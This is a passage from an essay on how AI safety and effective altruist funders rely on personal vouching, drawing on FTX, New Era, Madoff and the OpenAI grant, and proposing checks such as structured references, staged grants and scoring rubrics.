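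One person wrote in an email seen by TIME that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Others said the movement's leaders had attributed the concerns to ordinary start-up squabbles. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while a law firm was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond.

In the 2024 interview, MacAskill said that he had not taken sides in a messy dispute and had expected Alameda to fall apart. By his account, he stayed in touch with several people who had left, and by 2021 most of them thought they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX, the exchange Bankman-Fried started in 2019. An investor involved in the dispute congratulated Beckstead on his new job.

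Bouscal, however, told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill said he had since asked Mac Aulay, who agreed that the conversation was tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembered the argument being about something else. Neither account settles the matter, because Bouscal was reporting what she gathered right after the call and MacAskill was reporting what Mac Aulay later told him.

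MacAskill's support for Bankman-Fried seems to have discouraged complaints, whether or not MacAskill intended it to. One early employee kept quiet partly because Bankman-Fried was close to MacAskill and had influence over jobs in the movement. Another, who did warn people, said Bankman-Fried had told him that MacAskill and Karnofsky would never believe him. Donors should therefore be less reassured by an absence of complaints when the person has powerful friends.

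### A vouch by text message

In March 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk that Bankman-Fried might want to join him in buying Twitter. Fortune (2022) describes Musk as sceptical at first and quotes him asking whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". The messages, which became public in a lawsuit, also covered how much Bankman-Fried could contribute, and Fortune (2022) put the sum he might comfortably provide at between $3 billion and $8 billion.

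Musk then asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

Musk presumably wanted to know whether he could rely on Bankman-Fried in a deal worth billions. MacAskill gave an unqualified yes, but the reason he offered was about Bankman-Fried's goals. MacAskill still thinks it extremely unlikely that Bankman-Fried was pretending to believe in effective altruism. If MacAskill is right, the reason he gave Musk was true, but it was almost no evidence of honesty, because it would have been equally true of a believer who was stealing from his customers.

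Members of the movement later argued about whether MacAskill had only made an introduction. A commenter quoted in *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk* said he had done more, because he named sums of money and vouched for Bankman-Fried when Musk asked. The commenter was right. MacAskill could have relayed the offer and said that he knew Bankman-Fried's philanthropy but not his business. He later estimated that the two had met alone about half a dozen times, and said they had never spent time together as friends. But in an invitation that summer to a dinner for his new book, he had called Bankman-Fried "my friend".

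### Whether the professionals were fooled too

MacAskill points out that some of the world's leading venture capital firms, such as Sequoia, had vetted FTX and invested in it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MacAskill should have spotted the fraud. Halperin (2023), a lawyer who investigated the affair, pointed out that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty and testified that only they and he had known. Other employees close to them kept large sums on the exchange. The financial writer Michael Lewis followed the group for a book and did not notice the fraud.

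MacAskill became uneasy once, in September 2022, when he heard that FTX was trying to raise money in the Middle East. He asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering and the insider he knew best, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no. Singh was one of the three who later pleaded guilty, and he may have been one of the few insiders with a reason to lie, though MacAskill is unsure how much Singh knew at the time.

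The investors' mistake is a weaker excuse for MacAskill's vouching, because he had also heard the complaints from 2018. Suppose that one founder in 100 will commit a major fraud, and that senior colleagues accuse half of the fraudulent founders of lying but only 5% of the rest. Such an accusation raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 9%. If leading investors back honest founders twice as often as fraudulent ones, their investment lowers it only to about 5%. Someone who knew about both the complaints and the investments should have thought that Bankman-Fried was probably honest, but about five times as likely as other founders to be a fraud.

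An investor can accept a 5% chance that a founder is dishonest. If she expects to triple her money when he is honest and lose it all when he is not, she gets back 2.85 times her stake on average, and she has many other companies in her portfolio. An endorser who ties a whole movement's name to the same founder risks the reputations of people who never agreed to it.

Investors also rely on other people's checks. Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, agreed to pay almost $11.8 million and a law firm, Fenwick & West, $54 million to settle claims from people who had lost money. A settlement does not prove that either firm missed something obvious. But if investors trusted the professionals and philosophers trusted the investors, their shared confidence was much weaker evidence than several independent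 opinions would have been.

FTX's growth and its investors' confidence also depended partly on the fraud. Prosecutors said that from 2019 Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars of customers' money on Alameda's trades, his own investments, political donations and charity. So the success that persuaded his former colleagues they had been wrong about him came partly from stolen money. Even honest profits would have answered only their complaint about the risk of collapse, and would not have shown that he was honest.

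The complaint about accounts was easier to check than the one about character. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". An outsider in 2021 could have asked who sat on the board, who kept the books and whether customers' money was held separately from Alameda's. Bankman-Fried might have lied in reply, but documents could have shown that his answers were false.

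People in the movement also had a reason not to ask questions. The Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. He advised the fund without pay, so he did not profit personally. But one person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had been less rich.

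### What the collapse cost grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report on researchers at leading universities who never received the money they were promised. Others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

They had reason to worry. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can often reclaim gifts it made while insolvent, a process called clawback. This can apply even if the recipient was honest, because the company got nothing of value in return.

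Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of this money came from other donors who agreed to let the charity use their gifts for the settlement. The charity also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations with their own boards, which it expected to take one to two years.

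The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small AI safety organisation, had received a $1.25 million grant from FTX. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law said. It found the decision to return the money easy because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were ready to replace it. ARC returned the money in 2024, minus its legal and administrative costs. BERI also returned all its FTX money.

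Lightcone was in a much harder position because, by the time of the collapse, it had spent almost all of the roughly $4 million it had received, largely on the shared offices and websites that FTX had wanted to support. A grantee that had promptly spent its money as intended was therefore at greater risk than one that still had it. Lightcone offered the estate a large share of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate rejected the offer without countering and took legal action.

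Many smaller grantees waited to learn whether the estate would try to recover their grants. The deadline for new claims in American courts passed two years after the bankruptcy, but recipients in other countries may still face some risk.

FTX's customers recovered more than first expected. Cryptocurrency prices rose, and the estate sold FTX's stake in Anthropic for more than $880 million, Fortune (2025) reports. But the estate based repayments on prices on the day of the bankruptcy, so customers did not benefit when their coins rose in value afterward.

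Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish further details because of legal privilege and promises of confidentiality, so the public never learned what the investigators found about the 2018 warnings. Those warnings matter more than the fraud for judging the people who vouched for Bankman-Fried. A board member who had resigned said that some of the movement's leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted him as a good person.

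Britain's Charity Commission was satisfied that Effective Ventures' trustees had acted quickly after FTX's collapse to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest. But Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the inquiry also found that two trustees with links to FTX had not always made clear whether they were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation.

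### New Era and the charities that trusted it

Affinity fraud spreads through the trust members of a group have in one another. FTX was only partly an affinity fraud, because although Bankman-Fried found his first staff and lenders through effective altruism, he stole mainly from customers with no connection to it. A much clearer example is the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, which collapsed in 1995 after taking money from hundreds of American charities, many of them evangelical Christian.

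New Era's founder, John Bennett, told charities that a group of anonymous donors would double any money they deposited with him for several months. The donors did not exist. Bennett was running a Ponzi scheme, paying the first charities with the deposits of later ones. To return $200,000 to a charity that had deposited $100,000, he needed two new deposits of the same size, then four to pay those two, then eight. When New Era filed for bankruptcy, it owed $551 million and had $80 million in assets, according to Christianity Today's *Ministry Funds Lost in New Era Bankruptcy*.

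Bennett had a reputation as a warm and committed Christian, and he was associated with a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, a former Treasury secretary and the investor John Templeton. He also found recruiters closer to the charities. One pastor steered more than $1 million from church-related organisations to New Era, and his own church became its largest creditor, owed $27.6 million. A former White House official who advised other nonprofits earned $162,500 in one year as a consultant to New Era. A seminary president said some of the groups he had recruited gave "thank offerings".

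Many other endorsers were honest. They had deposited money, received twice as much back and told their friends. But an early depositor gets paid whether the programme is genuine or a Ponzi scheme, so the payments were not evidence that it was genuine. A board member of one ministry set aside his doubts because so many people he looked up to were satisfied with Bennett. Those people may have been reassured in the same way.

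Albert Meyer, who taught accounting at Spring Arbor College in Michigan, questioned the scheme when his college began sending it large sums. He also raised his concerns with other Christian organisations. Officials told him he was biting the hand that fed them.

New Era's tax return gave grounds for suspicion. Bennett said charities had to deposit their money with New Era because the interest would cover its expenses. In 1993 it took in $41.3 million and reported earnings of only $33,788. If each deposit had stayed in an account for half the year at 3% interest, New Era would have earned about $620,000. Barry Gardner, a financial consultant, noticed that if the anonymous donors were real, the charities could have left their money with an independent third party until the matching gift arrived.

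Some organisations did check and then ignored what they learned. A coalition of Christian colleges deposited $350,000 even though its lawyers and auditors had told it that the programme was unusual and that they could not declare it sound. The scheme collapsed in May 1995 after a series of stories in the Wall Street Journal (Smith 2020, *25 Years Ago*).

Charities that had made money then faced the same problem as FTX's grantees. The bankruptcy trustee asked hundreds of them to return a total of $174 million, much of which they had already spent, according to *Nonprofits in Fund-Raising Hoax Asked To Return Grants* (Sommerfeld, 1996). More than 1,200 groups turned out to have taken part, four times the first estimate. In *Foundation Scheme Leaves Schools in Shock* (Sommerfeld, 1995), a Christian school in Pennsylvania described going from plans for new land and computers to a $300,000 deficit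 in a $5 million budget.

### How distrust spread after Madoff

A fraud can also harm people outside it if donors stop trusting honest organisations. The best measurement comes from the collapse of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme in December 2008. Many of his victims were Jewish people and charities, who had trusted him partly because he was active in their community. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used court records to find the addresses of about 10,000 victims, and compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients did not.

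Advisers whose clients lived in areas with more victims (one standard deviation more per head) lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed. They were also 44% more likely to close in the next two years, though the baseline risk was only 2.7%. In postcodes with at least one victim, bank deposits rose by about 4%. Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients across the country withdrew $363 billion because of the fraud, about 21 times the $17 billion in court-ordered restitution. Four years later, the researchers saw no sign of the money coming back.

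The national total is extrapolated from differences between areas, so it is less certain than those differences. The financial crisis was also under way, and Madoff's victims were older and richer than average, which might have made their neighbours more cautious anyway. But the results held when Gurun and colleagues compared places with similar wealth, age and religious make-up, and these places had not diverged before the fraud came to light.

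The withdrawals were concentrated in states with many victims and a large Jewish population, which suggests that distrust spread through the same social ties as the trust had. Gurun and colleagues found no clear sign that clients punished advisers with custody of their assets more than other advisers, although custody makes it easier for an adviser to steal clients' money, as Madoff did. Advisers who helped their clients with financial planning, and so presumably knew them better, lost almost nothing.

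Nobody has done a similar study of AI safety donors after FTX. If they react as Madoff's neighbours did, they will become warier of everyone in the field except the people they know best. That would protect established grantees and make it even harder for strangers, who had nothing to do with the fraud, to get funding. It would also do little to prevent another fraud, since the movement knew Bankman-Fried well.

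### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A trusted person can also disappoint a donor without deceiving anyone. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in 2015. The grant was far larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the area. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

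Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It expected to have some influence on OpenAI's approach to safety, form relationships with leading researchers and be better able to respond if powerful AI arrived early. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned", although the two organisations had started with different assumptions and might disagree in future.

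The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy thought that existing relationships between its staff and OpenAI's would help them communicate.

These ties mattered for the advice behind the grant as well as the tone of the meetings. Open Philanthropy said it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most promising organisations for a partnership largely on the views of its technical advisers. So at least two of the people advising it worked for the organisation that got the money. They were probably among the best-informed people it could have asked, and it also consulted other AI labs and safety groups. But a donor who read only the conclusion would not have known how close the advisers were to the grantee.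 Such ties soon became harder to see, because Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of them. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it has generally not published them since August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

OpenAI then changed in ways the announcement had not predicted. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario and Daniela Amodei left and co-founded Anthropic, Christiano left and founded ARC, and Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he was back within a week. A board seat gave its holder much less influence when employees and investors wanted a different outcome.

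In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%. That stake and its rights to further shares were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

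The foundation also owns a special share that lets it choose almost the whole board and gives it sole authority over decisions on safety and security. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep these powers even if it sold the rest of its shares. Bracy belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, and wants regulators to make OpenAI explain to investors what this control could cost them. For someone who gave to the nonprofit in its early years, this control is the best evidence that part of the original plan survives. The value of the control depends on whether the foundation's directors would ever use it against the company's interests. California's attorney general approved the restructuring with conditions, and has told the coalition that an investigation into OpenAI is continuing.

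*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion when it filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had defeated a lawsuit by Musk, another early donor, who wanted to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken faith with its donors.

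It is unclear how much difference the $30 million made. Someone who later went through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky concluded that OpenAI would almost certainly have existed without it. OpenAI would probably have either run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or received more from its other funders. On this view, the grant delayed a change that many critics dislike. Another participant in that discussion wondered whether, without the grant, OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft before its money ran out. If not, the grant helped build one of the companies whose technology those critics fear.

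### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as how fast the computing power used in training grows. Open Philanthropy paid for much of Epoch's work, and many people concerned about AI risk relied on Epoch's figures. In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces and tests in which AI models can learn to do office jobs, and its stated aim is to automate all work.

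The founders argued that full automation would bring enormous economic growth, higher living standards and goods nobody can yet imagine. They also saw a huge market, since employers worldwide pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages. Critics in AI safety felt that money and trust given to help people understand AI had ended up helping companies build it faster. Some worried that Epoch's research had been useful to AI developers all along. Others objected to the goal of full automation, because most people live on what they earn from work.

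This was unlike FTX, because the three announced openly what they were doing and Epoch continued without them. Their views were also public beforehand. Barnett had argued against slowing AI down, and Erdil had long been sceptical that AI would transform the world within a few years. They were still careful researchers, but a donor who had heard only that would have been more surprised than one who had read their essays.

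A vouch for someone's character is a prediction that he will not steal, fake results or lie about what he is doing. It may be wrong, as it was with Bankman-Fried, but a former colleague has relevant evidence. She has much less evidence about what he will believe in five years or what he will do if an investor offers him $100 million. Suppose she correctly tells a donor that an applicant has a 90% chance of sharing the donor's aims. Suppose also that 7% of people who share those aims change their minds each year. Even if nobody lies, the chance falls to 63% after five years.

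Organisations can change more than individuals, because the people an endorser knew may leave. Amodei and Christiano might have judged their colleagues at OpenAI correctly in 2017, but within four years both had left. OpenAI's incentives had also changed, because training better models required far more money than donors could supply, and investors wanted a return. To warn Open Philanthropy, anyone who vouched for the founders' sincerity in 2017 would have had to foresee that change in incentives.

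Some changes of course are good. A researcher who finds that his approach does not work should drop it, and a donor who wants honest research should hope he does. The founders of Mechanize would say they followed the evidence. If the new work harms the cause the grant was meant to help, the donor can legitimately complain about the outcome, but that outcome is no reason to distrust the people who vouched for the founders' honesty.

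### What happened to the endorsers

The people who had backed Bankman-Fried kept much of their standing in AI safety. MacAskill could not discuss the affair in public for more than a year because Effective Ventures did not want its board members to speak during the investigation. He now works on the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, a research group that Manifund's regrantors have funded. Beckstead works on AI policy, and Tallinn remains one of the field's largest donors. Karnofsky, who received warnings about Bankman-Fried and led the grant to OpenAI, works at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, under its new name, still supplies most of the field's money.

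There were good reasons not to force these endorsers out. Nobody has shown that any of them knew about the fraud, and the grant to OpenAI was a gamble whose risks were stated in advance. If one bad outcome ended an endorser's career, endorsers would recommend only safe, familiar people. But relationships work as collateral only if endorsers lose something when a vouch goes wrong. These endorsers lost little, so donors have less reason to assume that concern for reputation will keep future endorsers careful.

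Mac Aulay had given the loudest warning, and she suffered more for it at the time. Some leaders already distrusted her because of internal politics at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they gave her account less weight. Her visa depended on her job at Alameda, so she had to leave the United States soon after she quit, and she later withdrew from the movement. People at Spring Arbor had called Meyer an alarmist, but he became something of a hero there after New Era collapsed.

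## Checks that make vouching more reliable

Donors can't rely on reputation alone to keep endorsers careful, but they can change what they ask endorsers and how they use the answers. Most of the checks below take little effort. Hardly anyone has tested them on research grants, so the evidence comes mainly from hiring.

### The same questions for every referee

If a donor asks "What do you think of her?", the referee chooses what to talk about, and most referees choose something nice. In a structured reference, the donor asks every referee the same questions about every applicant. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes a typical list of things to find out, including how competent the applicant is and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Those are the right subjects, but a friendly referee can cover all of them with general praise. Narrower questions make that harder:

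- How do you know the applicant, and do you share a home, an employer or a source of money?
- What have you seen the applicant do yourself, and what have you only heard from others?
- Of the last ten people you worked with at this level, how many would you fund before this one?
- What is the chance that the applicant will finish the first paper by June?

A donor who knows that the referee and the applicant share a home can better judge how far to discount the vouch. Asking what each referee saw in person helps to show whether a second vouch just repeats the first. Asking the referee to compare the applicant with other colleagues stops the referee from calling everyone excellent.

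Structured references probably share the advantages of structured interviews, though nobody seems to have tested this on grants. Each call takes about half an hour. Some good referees will refuse to give a number, and a donor should not hold that against the applicant.

The donor should write the forecasts down, because people forget what they expected. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, a judge looks back at a round in which investors bid to fund small projects. Three projects produced almost all the value. He had only a "fuzzy recall" of first thinking that one of them looked very promising, another too geeky and the third like a scam. He doubted that the investors, himself included, had been much good at picking winners.

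A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. An endorser who says 90% scores 0.01 if the paper appears and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an endorser who says 90% about everyone will do better than that only if more than 70% of them succeed.

### Scores recorded before discussion

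When several people judge a proposal together, the first opinion voiced tends to influence the others. To avoid this, each person can write down a score before the group talks.

Suppose three reviewers score projects from −5 to +5, and each is typically wrong by 2 points. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 1.2 points. If the reviewers influence one another enough for their errors to have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by about 1.7 points, so the three opinions are only as informative as about 1.4 independent ones.

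Discussion is still useful after reviewers have scored privately, because one reviewer may know something the others don't. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes a mixture of independent voting and discussion. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, by contrast, managers can read a colleague's write-up before they score an application. This saves time, but the first manager's mistakes can carry over into the other scores. The main drawback of private scoring is that every reviewer has to read the proposal itself.

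Private scores don't help if the applicant has already charmed all the reviewers. The fund then needs a reader who has never met the applicant, which could be an AI model. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications, in which an AI system was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that the programme had funded. It ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. But the test measured agreement with the programme's own choices, so a system that did well could also repeat any favouritism in them.

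### Keeping an endorser's record

A donor who knows how an endorser's earlier recommendations turned out can judge her by results instead of reputation. Ten recommendations are enough to distinguish most careful endorsers from careless ones. The careful endorser in the earlier examples is right 40% of the time, while one who vouches without regard to quality is right 10% of the time. If a donor trusts anyone who was right in at least three of ten recommendations, he will accept 83% of careful endorsers and only 7% of careless ones.

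An endorser who is only slightly too generous is much harder to detect. One who is right 25% of the time would still pass the same test 47% of the time. The donor also has to know which projects turned out to be good, which in AI safety is often a matter of opinion.

GiveWiki, a website that collected records of past donations, tried to rank AI safety projects by the track records of their donors. It combined public grant data with records that 36 donors supplied themselves, and covered 220 donors and 88 projects. It scored each donor's record using retrospective evaluations of past projects. Gifts from donors with strong records then counted for more in a project's score.

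Suppose one donor's record gives her gifts a weight of 10, while four other donors have a weight of 2 each. A project that only she supports would score 10, and a project that the other four support would score 8. GiveWiki's actual formula also included other factors.

One attraction of this method is that it relies on donations, which cost the giver money, rather than on free praise. But GiveWiki's top three projects, FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center, owed their positions largely to grants from professional funds, so a donor who followed the ranking would mostly have been following those funds. The ranking also barely separated the leading projects, 22 of which scored between 186 and 213. GiveWiki thought such close scores were plausible, since nobody can be confident which AI safety projects are best.

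More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 between them, wanted to follow GiveWiki's recommendations. GiveWiki does not seem to have published any test of whether the projects it recommended did better than others, and it is unclear what became of it.

Funds could keep similar records on their own grantmakers. A manager at one effective altruism fund thought it would be wrong never to evaluate past grants, but could not say whether or when the fund would do so because it was so short of time. The manager also expected to keep some of the results private, since they would show which grantees the fund thought had failed.

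### Paying endorsers for results

A donor could also pay endorsers more when the people they recommend do well. Beaman and Magruder tested this in Kolkata, India, in *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012). They recruited 561 men door to door and paid each 135 rupees (about $3), more than a typical day's income, to answer a survey and solve four puzzles. One puzzle was to arrange coloured swatches in a grid without repeating a colour in any row or column.

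Beaman and Magruder then offered each man a fee to return with a male friend or relative who would be good at the task. They assigned the terms at random. Some men were offered a fixed 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees, depending on how well the person they brought performed.

About 72% of the men came back with someone. The size of the fixed fee made no clear difference to whom they chose, but men who could earn the bonus were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. The drop for relatives is large, given that fewer than 15% of men brought one. Relatives exchanged far more gifts than co-workers did, so a man probably had more to gain by doing a relative a favour.

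The bonus improved only some men's choices. According to J-PAL's *Leveraging Social Networks for Job Referrals in India*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, men who had done well on the puzzles picked out skilled people only when their own pay depended on it. Men who had done badly showed little ability to find good candidates, however they were paid. Beaman and Magruder also found that these men could not predict how their candidates would do. Age and education did not fully explain the successful choices, so the abler men seem to have known something an employer could not easily have learned from an application.

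The bonus might also have led men to coach their friends or pay them to try harder. To prevent this, the researchers told both men, before the friend started, that the man who had brought him would get the full bonus regardless of how the friend performed. The results therefore show how a bonus affects whom men choose to bring.

The paper's model shows why the endorser's knowledge matters so much. Suppose she can recommend either the friend she thinks is abler or another friend, whose gratitude would be worth an extra $100 to her. She gets the bonus only if the person she recommends turns out to be able. If β is the chance that her judgement of a friend's ability is right, she will choose the abler friend only if:

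bonus > value of the favour ÷ (2β − 1)

The bonus has to be more than $125 ($100 ÷ 0.8) if she is right 90% of the time, and more than $500 if she is right 60% of the time. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, no bonus is large enough, because both friends are equally likely to earn it for her.

Even experts in AI safety often can't tell which research will matter, so a donor who paid endorsers for a project's eventual impact would have to offer large rewards and wait years to find out whether he owed them. He could instead pay for forecasts about things endorsers know well, such as whether an applicant will finish a project on time. He would then learn more about the applicant's reliability than about the value of the work.

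Bonuses also do not make people look beyond their usual contacts, as Beaman and colleagues found in Malawi.

Existing AI safety schemes mostly reward endorsers for being trusted. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, evaluators on its platform receive 2% of the money funders allocate to them, so someone trusted with $1 million earns $20,000. Funders can see records of evaluators' work, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful. But their pay depends on funders' current opinion of them, so a persuasive evaluator may earn more than an accurate one. Refills of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation budgets similarly depend on its recommenders' opinions. In Amravati, payments for truthful rankings improved accuracy without anyone having to know the truth, but no AI safety funder is known to have tried such payments.

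### Paying grants in stages

A donor who is unsure about a vouch can start with a small grant and pay the rest once there is some work to look at.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and, given one vouch, has a 40% chance of being good. The donor pays $10,000 at the start, reviews the work after three months, and pays the remaining $40,000 only if the project passes. He expects 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones to pass. Half of all projects would then pass, and 64% of those would be good. On average, the donor would spend $30,000 per project and fully fund 0.32 good ones, or about $94,000 for each good project. If he paid the full amount at the start, he would spend $125,000 for each good project.

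The saving depends on how informative the early work is. If 50% of good projects and 40% of bad ones passed, the cost would rise to about $138,000, more than if he had not staged the grant. This could easily happen in theoretical research, where three months may produce only a few failed ideas. In both cases, some good projects lose their funding halfway through, and a researcher may not want to leave a job for three months' pay.

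Giving money in stages can also turn research into a contest. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which gives eight teams $250,000 each and has them compete after six months for a $10 million round. The programme includes a "Demo Day", and Bak-Coleman compares it to a start-up accelerator. If the judges give much weight to the presentations, charming teams could still have the advantage that a longer look at their work was supposed to remove.

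One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a much stricter version of staged grants, in which AI companies would receive safety donations only while sensors on their computer chips showed they were following agreed rules. A commenter replied that most donations go to nonprofits, academics and small teams, not the big AI companies. He said donors tended to ask for specific results when trust was low and to give general support when it was high. The level of trust seems a sensible basis for deciding which grants to pay in stages.

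Each stage also adds a renewal decision, which is where the German bankers' favouritism did the most harm. The donor should therefore agree with the grantee in writing on what will be done by the review, and ask someone with no personal tie to the grantee to help judge the work.

### Facts to check in documents

A friend may wrongly believe that a charity has a functioning board. Some facts are better checked in documents, preferably ones from a government register, bank or auditor rather than the applicant.

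| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the money go? | Accounts or tax return | Figures that do not fit the story, such as New Era's tiny interest income |
| Can the organisation legally take the gift? | Register of charities or companies | No entry, or overdue filings |
| Who can dismiss the director? | List of board members | Only relatives, close friends or employees |
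| Who owns the organisation and can move its money? | Ownership papers and bank authorisations | One person controls everything |

Checking ownership papers could have shown whether Sam Bankman-Fried had made himself Alameda's sole owner, as a 2018 complaint alleged. Such checks might take an hour or two for an established charity, but they don't show whether its research is good.

Individual researchers have no board or published accounts. Donors often fund them through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the gift and passes it on. According to *Apply for funding*, Lightcone Commons decides whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, provides sponsorship. It accepts applications from any country but warns that sending money to Russia or India is almost impossible.

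In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers could only recommend grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran its own checks before paying. This separation helps because the people checking the paperwork did not choose the applicant. But the Centre checked whether grants fitted its charitable objectives, and a dishonest applicant could have passed that check.

### Public applications and comments

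Checks take less work for each donor if donors share them. The platform grantmaking.ai ran its first funding round in the summer of 2026 with money from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, successful applicants would get $5,000 to $50,000 each, and most of each application would be public. The organisers set aside $100,000 for commenters to give away, which left $900,000, enough for 18 to 180 grants. Manifund handled the payments, and individuals could apply without setting up a legal entity.

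Three people reviewed the applications: Gavin Leech, co-founder of Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader who has given more than $1.5 million to charity. Applicants had to report any other funding they received during the round, which helps donors avoid paying for the same work twice. Grantees promised short public updates every quarter, so readers could compare the endorsements with what the projects did.

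The organisers hoped that people who wrote thoughtful reviews would build a public record and perhaps become regrantors. Such a record would let someone without friends at a fund show good judgement. Public applications also make strangers' projects visible, although a reviewer like Kidd probably knows some of the applicants already.

A reader worried that reviewers would be swayed by the first few comments or by famous names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before they read the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' private scores from one another but decided against it for the first round. They do offer funders access to some private comments, which may encourage people to share criticism they would not post publicly.

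The organisers aimed to decide by 28 July, and hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the round went well. They do not seem to have published an overall report on the results. To learn whether the comments improved the decisions, they would need to record each reviewer's score before and after reading the comments, then check which scores better predicted the projects' progress. Lightcone Commons now also takes applications from grantmaking.ai, so projects that were not funded may be considered again.

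### The argument over scoring rubrics

A scoring rubric lists what a funder is looking for and how many points each item is worth. In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress, argued in an essay that AI safety funders badly needed rubrics. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund his group, which had run out of money and stopped work. He had reason to resent the funders' methods, but he also knew first-hand how little they explained.

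He had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and everyone could see the final scores.

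He thought a rubric would make funders decide what mattered most to them and show applicants what to aim for. It would also make favouritism harder, since an evaluator who wanted to help a friend would have to falsely claim that the project met the criteria. Funders could still overrule the total score if they wrote down why.

By contrast, Open Philanthropy's rejection letter praised his group's policy thinking but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", without saying how it had judged them. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria, such as an applicant's record and strategic judgement, but says it applies them holistically. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told him, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." This left the applicant unable to answer the criticisms, because he didn't know who had made them. A written list of criteria would at least have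 shown what those people had been asked to judge.

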